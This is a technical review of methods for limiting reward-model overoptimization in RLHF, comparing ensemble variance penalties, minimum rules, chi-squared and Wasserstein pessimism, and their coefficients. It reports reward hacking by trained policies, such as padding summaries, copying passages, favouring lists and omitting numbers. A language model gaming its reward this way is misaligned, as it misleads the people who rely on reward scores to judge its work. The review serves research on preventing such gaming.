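Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of a reward model on identical data with identical settings. Only the random seed differed, which determined the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

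- **Mean:** the average of the five scores.
- **Minimum:** the lowest of the five scores.
- **Variance penalty:** mean − λ · variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

Suppose the five models score answer A at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and answer B at 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 5.0, because B exploits an error in the last model. B has the higher mean, 2.2 to 2.0, but A has the higher minimum, 1.9 to 1.5. The variances are 0.004 for A and 1.96 for B, so subtracting λ times the variance from the mean ranks A above B once λ exceeds about 0.1.

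Using the ensemble's lowest score leaves no coefficient to tune, but the pessimism increases with the number of models. If the scores for an answer are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.5 below.

The right λ depends on the unit of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ has to halve to keep the same ranking, whereas β has to double. If the penalty is k standard deviations instead, k can stay the same, because the standard deviation has the same unit as the score.

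The arbitrary zero point also matters, because each reward model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. If one model's constant is 3 points below the others', that model will nearly always supply the minimum, and the ensemble will score responses almost as that model would alone. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) prevented this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls all the models toward the same zero.

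Reward models trained from different seeds should give similar scores where the preference data closely determine the score. Otherwise, their scores depend on chance differences in training. Disagreement is therefore a rough measure of uncertainty from limited data. It doesn't measure errors that all the models share, such as those learned from the same biased labels.

### Coste and colleagues' experiments

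Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using open models. A reward model of 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, served as the gold model. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the proxies learned from those labels. In some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

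The experiments used best-of-N sampling up to N = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats by the usual formula. With 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimizing the ensemble mean led to overoptimization, but optimizing the minimum or the variance-penalized mean did not, at least up to that N.

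In PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding one with β = 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it required β = 0.2, which led to a much lower final gold score. An engineer who uses both forms of pessimism can therefore set β much lower, but how large λ must be depends on β.

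The penalty limited disagreement among the reward models, as intended. With noisy labels, the variance among them grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% with λ = 0.1.

Coste and colleagues also varied λ, for ensembles of different sizes and with and without label noise, and compared the final gold scores. They describe the good range only as "most reasonable values" and suggest that λ may need no tuning. The best value for best-of-N was 0.5, and they kept it when they compared final policies across proxy sizes and optimization methods. The table shows how often the gold model scored the ensemble's answers above those from a single reward model, with noisy labels:

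| Proxy size and method | Mean | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million, best-of-N | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million, best-of-N | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion, best-of-N | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million, PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion, PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

So one value did carry over from best-of-N to PPO and across a nearly 200-fold range of proxy sizes. However, these settings share a lot, including the gold model, prompts, policy and ensemble recipe. The study did not test whether 0.5 would suit another dataset. If a reward model's scores were twice as large, 0.5 would have the same effect as 1.0 has here.

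The wide range of good values may also mean that λ mattered little. In best-of-N, averaging alone brought most of the benefit, and the penalty added 0.4 to 3.6 points. The penalty added more in PPO, which moves the policy further.

The design also left out an important kind of error, systematic bias in the labels. The gold model both produced the labels and scored the results, so its own biases counted as correct. Randomly flipping labels adds noise, but it doesn't push the labels in one direction, as human labelers would if they consistently preferred longer answers.

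Five reward models take about five times as much compute to train and run as one, and Coste and colleagues found little benefit from adding a fifth model to four. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a merged reward model, reviews designs that need less compute. Some share one large network and have several small output layers, others give each member its own small set of added weights (LoRA), and others average the weights of several models into one. LoRA ensembles did better against reward hacking than ensembles of output layers. Averaging the weights leaves a single score, so there is no disagreement to subtract. Ensemble members that share most of their weights probably share more of their errors.

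### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much it matters whether an ensemble's members share their pretraining. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five versions at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. They built some ensembles from five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and others from five that shared their pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, like the ensembles of Coste and colleagues.

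The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one only 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining, and 40% if they did not.

More varied ensembles gave better results. The win rate is how often a reward model larger than any of those tested scored the chosen summary above one from the original policy. With best-of-64 and the largest reward models tested, the win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for the mean of an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% for the mean of an ensemble with different pretraining seeds. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean lowered the ensembles' win rates slightly, to 87.2% and 89.5%. For the smallest reward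 models with different pretraining seeds, the subtraction raised the win rate slightly, from 72.1% to 73.1%.

Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the multiple of the standard deviation at k = 1 rather than tuning it. One of their PPO results suggests that the best k varies with the ensemble. When they trained a dialogue model with β = 0.025 against the smallest reward models, subtracting the standard deviation raised the judge's average score from 0.04 to 0.24 for the ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, but lowered it from 1.22 to 0.64 for the one with different pretraining seeds. These differences may be partly due to chance, but they don't support using the same k for every ensemble.

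Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds let through five kinds of reward hacking:

- About half of the dialogue model's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries also copied passages from the post that were twice as long.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
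- The same news summaries left out numbers.

In each case, policies trained against individual members of the ensemble drifted the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

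No value of λ corrects an error that all the reward models share. If every model overrates lists by one point, a list's mean score is one point too high, but the variance of its scores is unchanged. The combined score is therefore one point too high whatever the value of λ, and so is the minimum score across the models. A larger λ can make things worse, because it lowers the scores of honest answers on which the models disagree but not the score of the list.

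*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no other calculation from the scores can solve the problem either. Lists might really be one point better, or every reward model might overrate them by one point. The scores would be identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires outside evidence about quality or an assumption about the errors.

They also show how little disagreement reveals about the total error. Write each reward model's error as c + u, where c is common to all J models and u is independent for each. Then

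variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

For five reward models with Var(u) = 1, the expected disagreement is 0.8 regardless of their common error c. But the variance of the error in their mean reward rises from 0.2 with no common error to 1.2 when Var(c) = 1.

Afrin and Shihab audited language-model judges and reward models, and estimated that averaging four of them reduced the error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would. They measured the errors against another learned model. Random noise in that model looks like an error the four share, so the true number may be higher than 1.5.

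They also compared the combining rules on mathematics problems, using five reward models to choose the best of 32 answers. The mean chose a correct answer for 12 of 120 test problems, and the minimum and an uncertainty penalty each did so for 13. This is weak evidence, since only 3% of the sampled answers were correct, but it gives no reason to think that subtracting disagreement is much better than averaging.

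### Penalizing unusual answers

If all the reward models fail on unfamiliar answers, an alternative is to measure unfamiliarity directly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-N with a single reward model. They take the internal activations of the reward model's tenth layer and train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce them. The predictor trains only on typical answers, which the language model itself generated for training problems. At selection time, a large prediction error indicates that an answer is unlike the typical ones. The combined score is

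proxy reward − w · (prediction error)²

The paper calls the weight λ. The method reverses an older idea from reinforcement learning, which encourages exploration by giving a program a bonus for reaching situations that its predictor handles badly. The method needs no human labels for the predictor, and the extra computation is of the same order as scoring the answer.

Yu and colleagues generated answers with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters and counted an answer as good if it was correct. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it there, on the harder MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from outside mathematics. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512:

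| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and reduced it on the other two benchmarks. But on those two, the penalty worked best without the reward model. The reward model did more harm than good there, and the penalty only needed to favor ordinary answers.

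Part of the benefit on GSM8K may come from formatting. The prompt specified a format for the final number, and Yu and colleagues note that most answers to the easier problems contain the right number but some don't follow the format. The penalty lowers the scores of these misformatted answers because they look unusual. This correction is useful, but it is narrower than recognizing bad reasoning.

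To choose the weight, they standardized the reward and the penalty and mixed them in different proportions, from reward only (w = 0) to penalty only (w = 1). They measured accuracy on GSM8K:

| w | Accuracy at the best N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

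On GSM8K, any weight from 0.6 to 1 worked well, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the method needs no delicate tuning. Their appendix gives the standard weight as 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another, but the main results fit 0.8. The best weight did not carry over to the other two benchmarks, where the penalty alone beat the mixture. Yu and colleagues expect the best weight to vary with the task and the reward model.

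The predictor's capacity also has to be chosen by hand. A predictor with the reward model's full architecture reproduced the activations more accurately than a simpler one but gave lower accuracy on GSM8K, apparently because it also reproduced the activations for unusual answers.

This signal can catch an error that a whole ensemble shares if the bad answers look unusual. It would probably miss the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found, because about 8% of the answers in their data were already lists. A single list therefore doesn't look unusual, even though the share of lists in the policy's output does. The penalty also lowers the scores of good answers that are unusual.

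Yu and colleagues prove that the method works in a much simpler setting, where answers are points drawn from a normal distribution. The true reward is linear and depends only on certain familiar directions. The reward model is also linear, and it is correct in the familiar directions but wrong in the others. The predictor learns perfectly from data that vary only in the familiar directions, so its error measures how far an answer goes in the others.

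If w is at least about as large as the reward model's error per unit of movement in the unfamiliar directions, the loss compared with the best of the N answers stays below a limit that doesn't depend on N. The best answer's reward grows like √(log N), so the loss becomes a negligible fraction of it as N increases. Plain best-of-N loses the same fraction at every N, which is 29% if the error's variance equals that of the true reward.

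An engineer can't use the theorem to choose w, because the required value depends on the size of the reward model's error, which is unknown. Choosing a very large w is not safe, since the upper bound on the loss grows in proportion to w. The setting also differs from practice in two ways. In the experiments, the predictor's training answers and the candidates came from the same language model, so the training data did not leave out the unfamiliar directions. In the theorem, plain best-of-N keeps improving as N grows, though more slowly than it should. The theorem therefore covers selection on noise but not the decline in true reward that the method is meant to prevent.

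### What tuning the penalty requires

Accuracy on held-out preference pairs can't show which λ is best. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy but still selected different answers. Coste and colleagues found that a reward model's validation loss did not predict whether it would lead to overoptimization. The model with the highest loss did not lead to it, while some with lower losses did.

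An engineer instead needs true-reward labels on optimized outputs, which means optimizing against the combined score for each candidate λ and having people, or another trustworthy judge, rate the results. This takes fairly little work for best-of-N, because the engineer can generate and score the answers once, work out which one each λ would choose, and collect ratings only for those. In reinforcement learning, each λ needs its own training run. If β also needs tuning, trying five values of each takes 25 runs. Coste and colleagues could get the labels from a gold model, and Yu and colleagues from an answer key, but an engineer working with human preferences has neither.

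The judge used to tune λ must not share the reward models' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues first judged their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. The same policies showed more reward hacking when judged by a separate language model that had not been trained on those data. An engineer who tuned λ with the larger reward model could easily have chosen too small a value.

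Even good labels apply only to the level of optimization at which the engineer collected them. In Yu and colleagues' sweep, a weight of 0.4 came within 2 points of the best accuracy when N was chosen well for each weight, but fell 5 points short at N = 512. One possible reason, based on Afrin and Shihab's analysis, is that the amount by which the chosen answer's score overstates its quality can grow like √(log N), if the ensemble's mean error has no heavy tail. Going from N = 32 to N = 12,500 raises that bound by 65%. More search also finds stranger answers, for which disagreement is a less reliable guide. A λ that suits heavy optimization may also be too strong for light optimization, where there are few exploits to prevent and the penalty mostly discards good answers.

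Coste and colleagues' results are more encouraging on this point. When they extended PPO from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with noisy labels, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best. But these runs also used a KL penalty of 0.01, which probably limited how much further the policy could move.

The right strength may also depend on whether the model will be trained further. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data led to more reward hacking when the model later continued learning online. So a setting that looks safe at the end of the first stage could be a poor choice for the two stages together.

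Changing the form of the penalty does not remove the need to set its strength. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) replaces the subtraction with a reciprocal discount, which lowers the reward more smoothly but still has an overall coefficient and two weights for different sources of uncertainty. An engineer who can't afford the labels needs another way to set λ, such as the formula λ = 1/(2β), which ties it to the KL coefficient β.

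## Penalty coefficients derived from theory

Theorists have derived several formulas for the strength of pessimism, the simplest of which is λ = 1/(2β). A formula can replace tuning only if the engineer knows or can measure every quantity in it.

### A confidence region for the reward model

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of m features of the prompt and answer:

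r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

The features φ are fixed. They could be the activations of a pretrained language model just before its output layer. Labelers choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and only the weights θ are unknown. The method, pessimistic maximum likelihood, has three steps:

1. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood, as in ordinary reward-model training.
2. Collect all weights within a certain radius of the fitted ones. The distance between two sets of weights is the root mean square difference between the reward gaps that they predict for the training pairs.
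3. Give each policy the lowest average reward that any of these weights assign to it, and choose the policy for which this figure is highest.

The lowest average reward has a closed form:

fitted average reward − radius × √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z)

Here z is the policy's average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector v, and Σ is the average of u uᵀ over the training pairs, where u is the difference between the features of the two answers. The square root measures data coverage. It is large when the policy's answers differ from v in ways that the compared answers rarely differed from each other. So the expression is a lower confidence bound, and the radius is its multiple k. The theory also gives the radius:

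radius = C · √[(m + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n)], with γ = 1/(2 + eᵇ + e⁻ᵇ)

where n is the number of comparisons, δ is the probability that the true weights lie outside the region, b is the largest absolute reward, and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. (The full formula adds a regularization term for cases where the comparisons leave some directions untested.)

Suppose a reward model with 4,096 features is trained on 100,000 comparisons, with rewards between −5 and 5 and δ = 0.05. Then 1/γ is 150, and the square root of 4,099/100,000 is 0.20. With C = 1, the radius is about 30.

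If all rewards lie between −5 and 5, the reward gap between two answers lies between −10 and 10, so the gaps given by two sets of weights can differ by at most 20. A region of radius 30 therefore contains every permitted set of weights, including those that reverse all the labelers' preferences. The method then picks the policy whose average features are closest to v, whatever the labelers chose.

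The penalty also multiplies the radius by the square root, which is typically √4,096, or 64, for a single answer that differs from v about as much as two answers in a training pair differ from each other. The penalty would then be about 1,900 points on a scale that is 10 points wide. Averaging over prompts reduces z, but it would have to reduce it enormously to bring the penalty within that scale.

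The radius is large mainly because γ, the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at a gap of b, is small. At a gap of 5, labelers choose the better answer 99.3% of the time, so another label adds very little information about the size of the gap. The formula uses the slope at that gap for every comparison, even when the actual gap is smaller. Since the radius is proportional to 1/√n, reducing it from 30 to 1 would take about 93 million comparisons.

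The formula may even understate the radius. With rewards between −5 and 5, the gap between two rewards can reach 10, where the slope of the logistic function is 1/22,000 instead of 1/150. Zhu and colleagues use 2b in place of b in their theorem for splitting rankings into pairs. For rankings of two answers, that theorem covers the same estimator and gives a radius of about 4,460. The larger radius looks correct, because the curvature of the likelihood depends on gaps between rewards, not on single rewards.

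The theorem guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, the chosen policy falls short of the best policy by at most the radius times the best policy's coverage term. The data therefore have to cover good answers, but not every answer a policy might give. Ordinary maximum likelihood lacks this guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which maximizing the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are, while the loss of the pessimistic version shrinks like 1/√n. They also prove that no method can improve on their rate, √(m/n), by more than a constant factor. These are good reasons to be pessimistic, but in the example the theorem only bounds the shortfall at 30 times the coverage term, even though the shortfall can never exceed 10.

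The square root is the part of the penalty an engineer can use. It can be computed for a linear reward model, and it ranks answers by how poorly the data cover them. The engineer can replace the radius with a much smaller multiplier k, but trying several values of k is tuning again. The reference vector v must also be chosen, and Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data. They note that the method may not be directly implementable when the whole reward model is a neural network. They also offer their analysis as a rationale for KL penalties like InstructGPT's, but they give no value for β. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) say in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that uncertainty penalties built on such a square root offer no guidance towards a practical method for modern language models.

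### Tying the markdown to β

The formula λ = 1/(2β) comes from a different worst case. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward of an answer as a random quantity with distribution p, which could be the spread of an ensemble's scores. An imaginary adversary replaces p with a less favorable distribution Q, but pays η for each nat of KL divergence between them. The effective reward is what remains after the adversary's best move:

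minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + η · KL(Q ‖ p)]

The solution follows the same steps as the tilted policy π*. Let Q* be p with each reward r reweighted by exp(−r/η) and then normalized. The expression in brackets equals

η · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − η log E[exp(−r/η)]

where E is the average under p. Only the first term depends on Q, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The effective reward is therefore −η log E[exp(−r/η)], which economists call the entropic risk measure.

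If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−r/η)] = exp(−μ/η + σ²/(2η²)), and the effective reward, −η log E[exp(−r/η)], is exactly μ − σ²/(2η). This is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with λ = 1/(2η), so setting η equal to the KL coefficient β gives λ = 1/(2β). Without the normal assumption, the effective reward also yields their other two rules as limits. It approaches the mean of the scores when η is very large and the minimum when η is very small.

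Suppose eight of ten reward models give a suspicious answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the sample variance is 1.6.

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact rule | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −0.84 | −6.6 |
| 0.01 | 50 | −0.98 | −78.6 |

The exact rule can't fall below the lowest score, −1, because no distribution over these ten scores has a lower average. The normal approximation is already far below −1 at β = 0.1, because a normal distribution has a tail that extends past the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues point out this defect but still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because the exact rule is sensitive to single low scores. The approximation also depends on a variance that is hard to estimate. With five models, the estimate's typical relative error is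 71%, which would move the effective reward in the example by almost 6 points at β = 0.1.

The exact rule has a different problem at small β: it adds little to taking the minimum score, which needs no formula. Values of around 0.01 to 0.02 worked in practice for InstructGPT and for Coste and colleagues. At those values, the rule gives nearly the minimum whenever scores differ by more than a few tenths of a point.

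The formula responds correctly to the scale of the scores, because it halves λ whenever β doubles. The product λβ is therefore 0.5 on any scale and can be compared with the product of tuned values. Coste and colleagues' values, β = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, give 0.005. At that β, the formula would have given λ = 50, a hundred times their value.

Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may make up for badly calibrated variances. That could explain the gap only if the ensemble overstated its squared error about a hundredfold. But shared errors make an ensemble understate it, which would call for a larger λ, not a smaller one. A more likely explanation is that η shouldn't equal β, since β limits the policy's distance from the reference policy, while η limits how far the adversary can distort the reward. The paper equates the two "for simplicity" but says that they need not coincide. It allows η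 to be any multiple of β, depending on the desired degree of pessimism, so the engineer still has to choose that multiple.

In the tilted policy, each reward model alone would multiply an answer's probability by exp(r/β). Setting η = β makes the combined multiplier the harmonic mean of these individual ones, which a single low value pulls down sharply. But nothing in the derivation singles out the harmonic mean, and the pessimism comes from the decision to assume an adversary. The paper's Bayesian derivation, which averages over the uncertain reward instead, leads to the arithmetic mean of the same multipliers. If the reward is normally distributed, the effective reward is then μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the score. At β = 1, the suspicious answer would get 1.79 instead of 0.43.

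Even with η settled, the formula needs a variance that matches the reward model's actual squared error. Hahami and colleagues observe that ordinary preference labels harm calibration, because a labeler who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure give the same label. They recommend collecting confidence levels and training with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as the Brier score. They suggest getting the variance from an ensemble or a Bayesian last layer. The Bayesian last layer, like Zhu and colleagues' model, applies uncertain weights to fixed features. It gives each score a normal distribution, which makes the approximation exact. They report no training experiment, so there is no evidence yet on whether a policy trained with λ = 1/(2β) does better than one trained with a tuned λ.

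### A penalty that matches the reward model's error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take the reward model as given and ask how much true reward anyone can get out of it. They describe its quality by a single number for each prompt, ε, the root mean square difference between proxy and true reward over answers from the reference policy. A policy that gives other answers may meet larger errors. How much larger depends on

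S(π) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

S is 1 for the reference policy itself. If π gives only answers from a set that the reference policy draws from 1% of the time, in the same relative proportions, S is 100. The average absolute error under π equals the average, under the reference policy, of π/π_ref times the absolute error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √S · ε. Limiting S therefore limits how much the policy can gain from the reward model's errors, even if nobody knows which answers have them.

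A limit on KL divergence doesn't work this way, as Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed errors showed. Suppose the reward model is correct except on one rare answer, and a policy raises that answer's probability to 10%. In each row of this table, ε is 0.1:

| Answer's probability under the reference policy | Error in its score | KL divergence | S | Average error the policy gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
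| 1 in 10 thousand | 10 | 0.6 nats | 101 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 1.1 nats | 10,001 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1,000 | 1.5 nats | 1,000,001 | 100 |

√S and the error gained both grow a hundredfold from the first row to the last, while KL hardly changes. The rarer an answer is, the less the ratings of ordinary answers reveal about it. S depends directly on this rarity, while KL depends only on its logarithm.

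The chi-squared divergence is (S − 1)/2, so a penalty on it is a penalty on S. The policy then maximizes

average proxy reward − κ · (S(π) − 1)/2

where κ is the coefficient. Setting the derivative to zero for each answer gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max{(r(x, y) − ν)/κ, 0}

with ν chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. An answer's probability now grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad answer once in a million, and the proxy scores it 2 points above everything else. With a KL penalty and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives this answer 99.8% of the time. With a chi-squared penalty and κ = 0.1, it gives it 0.002% of the time.

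Huang and colleagues apply this penalty when the model answers a prompt, without retraining it. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, draws N answers from the reference policy, scores them, and uses the scores to compute ν. It then accepts an answer with score r at random, with probability proportional to max{(r − ν)/κ, 0}. For rewards between 0 and R, it needs roughly R/κ draws. Sampling from the KL-penalized policy in the same way can take exp(R/β) draws. With R = 1 and a coefficient of 0.1, that is about 22,000 draws instead of 10.

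Let S* be the value of S for the policy that one would like to match. The theorem bounds the shortfall in true reward, up to an unspecified constant factor, by

√S* · ε + κ · S* + ε²/κ

The second term is the cost of too much pessimism and the third the cost of too little. Their sum is smallest at

κ = ε/√S*

and the bound then becomes 3√S* · ε. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than a quarter of √S* · ε, so apart from constants the method is optimal. They also cite an earlier proof that a KL penalty can miss this bound whatever its coefficient.

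With ε = 0.1 and S* = 100, the formula gives κ = 0.01 and a bound of 3 (times the constant). If κ is four times too large or too small, the bound rises to 5.25, so a moderately wrong guess is tolerable. But an engineer who knows ε and not S* might set κ = ε, which would raise the bound to 11.

ε and S* are usually unknown. Estimating ε requires true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's answers, on the same scale as the proxy, and preference labels don't provide these. S* depends on how often the reference policy already gives the desired answers. Both also vary from prompt to prompt.

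In mathematics, an engineer with an answer key can measure everything in the formula on practice problems. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability q, the same policy restricted to correct solutions has S* = 1/q, and the formula becomes κ = ε√q. The engineer can also use the key to measure the errors in the scores. But the engineer can just as well measure accuracy at several values of κ and pick the best, which avoids the unspecified constants.

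Huang and colleagues chose κ in this way for their experiments. They acknowledge that the optimal coefficient depends on quantities that may be unknown, and report that tuning it is important for good performance. With Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, as the reference policy, they compared InferenceTimePessimism at its best κ with best-of-N at N = 8,192. They measured the percentage improvement in accuracy over the reference policy on three benchmarks with four reward models. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% and the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. The pessimistic method did better in eight of the twelve combinations, though many of the differences were not statistically significant.

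The comparison favors the pessimistic method, because κ was tuned while N was left at a large value, where overoptimization is likely. In theory, best-of-N is worse in general even with a well-chosen N, and its shortfall shrinks like ε^(2/3) instead of ε. The tests couldn't really show this difference, because their answers were simply right or wrong, and in that case the analysis predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal.

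In this method, κ sets the pessimism separately from N, so N can be as large as the computing budget allows. In best-of-N, by contrast, a larger N both improves the search and reduces pessimism. For any fixed κ, the bound holds at every sufficiently large N, but accuracy may still decline somewhat as N grows if it started above the level the bound guarantees.

### A radius measured with a stronger reward model

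Since ε is unknown because the true reward is, one can try measuring the proxy against a better reward model. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this to set a radius around the rewards. They count as plausible every set of rewards whose absolute differences from the proxy scores, summed over all possible answers to a prompt, come to at most ρ. (They start from distributions over rewards and measure their distance with the Wasserstein metric, the least cost of moving one distribution onto another. Only average rewards matter for the policy, so the condition reduces to this sum.)

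The usual robust method maximizes the policy's reward in the worst plausible case. Wang and colleagues find this too pessimistic and instead minimize the worst-case regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same rewards. Suppose three answers score 2, 1.5 and 0, and ρ is 1. The usual method splits the probability equally between the first two answers, because lowering the score of the most likely answer does the most damage. Minimizing regret gives the first answer 75% and the second 25%.

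In both cases, a very large radius ρ leads to the uniform distribution over all possible answers, nearly all of which are gibberish for a language model. Setting β too high is safer, because it gives back the reference policy, which is at least usable.

The training algorithm is a modification of GRPO. It adds a bonus to answers that have high proxy scores but low probability under the current policy, so that the policy doesn't concentrate on one answer too early. The sum over all possible answers is impossible to compute, so the algorithm rescales probabilities and radius to the group of G answers sampled for each prompt. The radius also grows during training:

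rescaled radius = ρ₀ + a · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Wang and colleagues propose estimating ρ₀ from a small set of pilot prompts. The initial policy answers the prompts, the proxy and a stronger reward model both score the answers, and the total discrepancy per prompt is the first guess for ρ₀. Wang and colleagues then tune the remaining settings, including a, on held-out prompts, with the stronger model as the judge.

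An inequality motivates the second term. For any t > 0, the proxy's average error under the policy is at most 1/t times the sum of the KL divergence and a term that depends only on the reference policy. The coefficient a stands in for 1/t, but the inequality doesn't determine t, and the other term contains the unknown errors. In the main experiment, a was 10 and the best policy's KL divergence from the reference was about 32 nats, so the growth term would have been about 325. The default fixed radius was 2.5 times G, or 20 for a group of eight. If the growing radius started from a similar value, the tuned coefficient contributed far more to the radius at that point than the measured discrepancy did.

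The experiment trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with five seeds per method. The regret method's best gold reward during training was 1.43 above the initial policy's, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO, 1.00 for an ensemble with a variance penalty and 0.79 for the usual robust method. The advantage over GRPO is real but modest, and the comparison didn't include GRPO with a tuned KL penalty. The policy updates never used the gold model. But if the gold model was also the stronger model used to select the settings, as the description suggests, the regret method was tuned with the same model that evaluated it.

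Wang and colleagues also prove that the regret method earns at least as much true reward as the usual robust method whenever the proxy ranks all answers correctly. This supports their choice of the regret method but not any particular radius. If the ranking is correct, the top-scoring answer is the best one, so the best radius is zero.

### DPO without the data distribution

The chi-squared theory assumes that the reward model's error is small on answers from the reference policy. Using the same idea in DPO requires that the preference data consist of such answers, or at least that the engineer know the distribution they came from. Barla and colleagues note that preference data often doesn't meet either condition. UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute.

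The PEPO method uses an ensemble of policies. It splits the preference data into L separate parts and trains one policy on each part with a version of DPO. To combine the policies, it puts their probabilities on a common scale, gives each answer the lowest of its L probabilities, and renormalizes. In DPO a policy's probabilities imply a reward, β · log(π/π_ref), so the lowest probability corresponds to the lowest reward. PEPO therefore applies the minimum rule for ensembles without using separate reward models, and the strength of its pessimism depends on L.

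The theory gives a formula for L:

L = 3.5 · log(number of prompts × (number of possible answers)² / δ), rounded up

A smaller L may not make the combined reward pessimistic enough, and a larger one leaves each policy with less data. The formula contains no unknown constant and doesn't involve the data distribution, so the claim in the paper's title is correct in the theorem's setting, where every prompt and answer is a separate entry in a finite table and nothing learned about one answer carries over to another. With 1,000 prompts, 100 possible answers to each and δ = 0.05, L is 67. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, L is more than 7,000. The bound on the shortfall also grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, which makes the bound meaningless for real text.

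Barla and colleagues used two or three policies, treating the number of policies, L, as a hyperparameter. Two were enough to stop the decline in quality for two models with 7 billion parameters, and three were enough for a Llama model with 8 billion. For the two smaller models, a higher L made the results worse, as the theory predicts, because each policy saw less data. The training loss also has a margin that should be larger for uncertain pairs. The theory derives this margin from how often each pair occurs in the data, but Barla and colleagues set it by hand too, and found that it made little difference in the range they tried.

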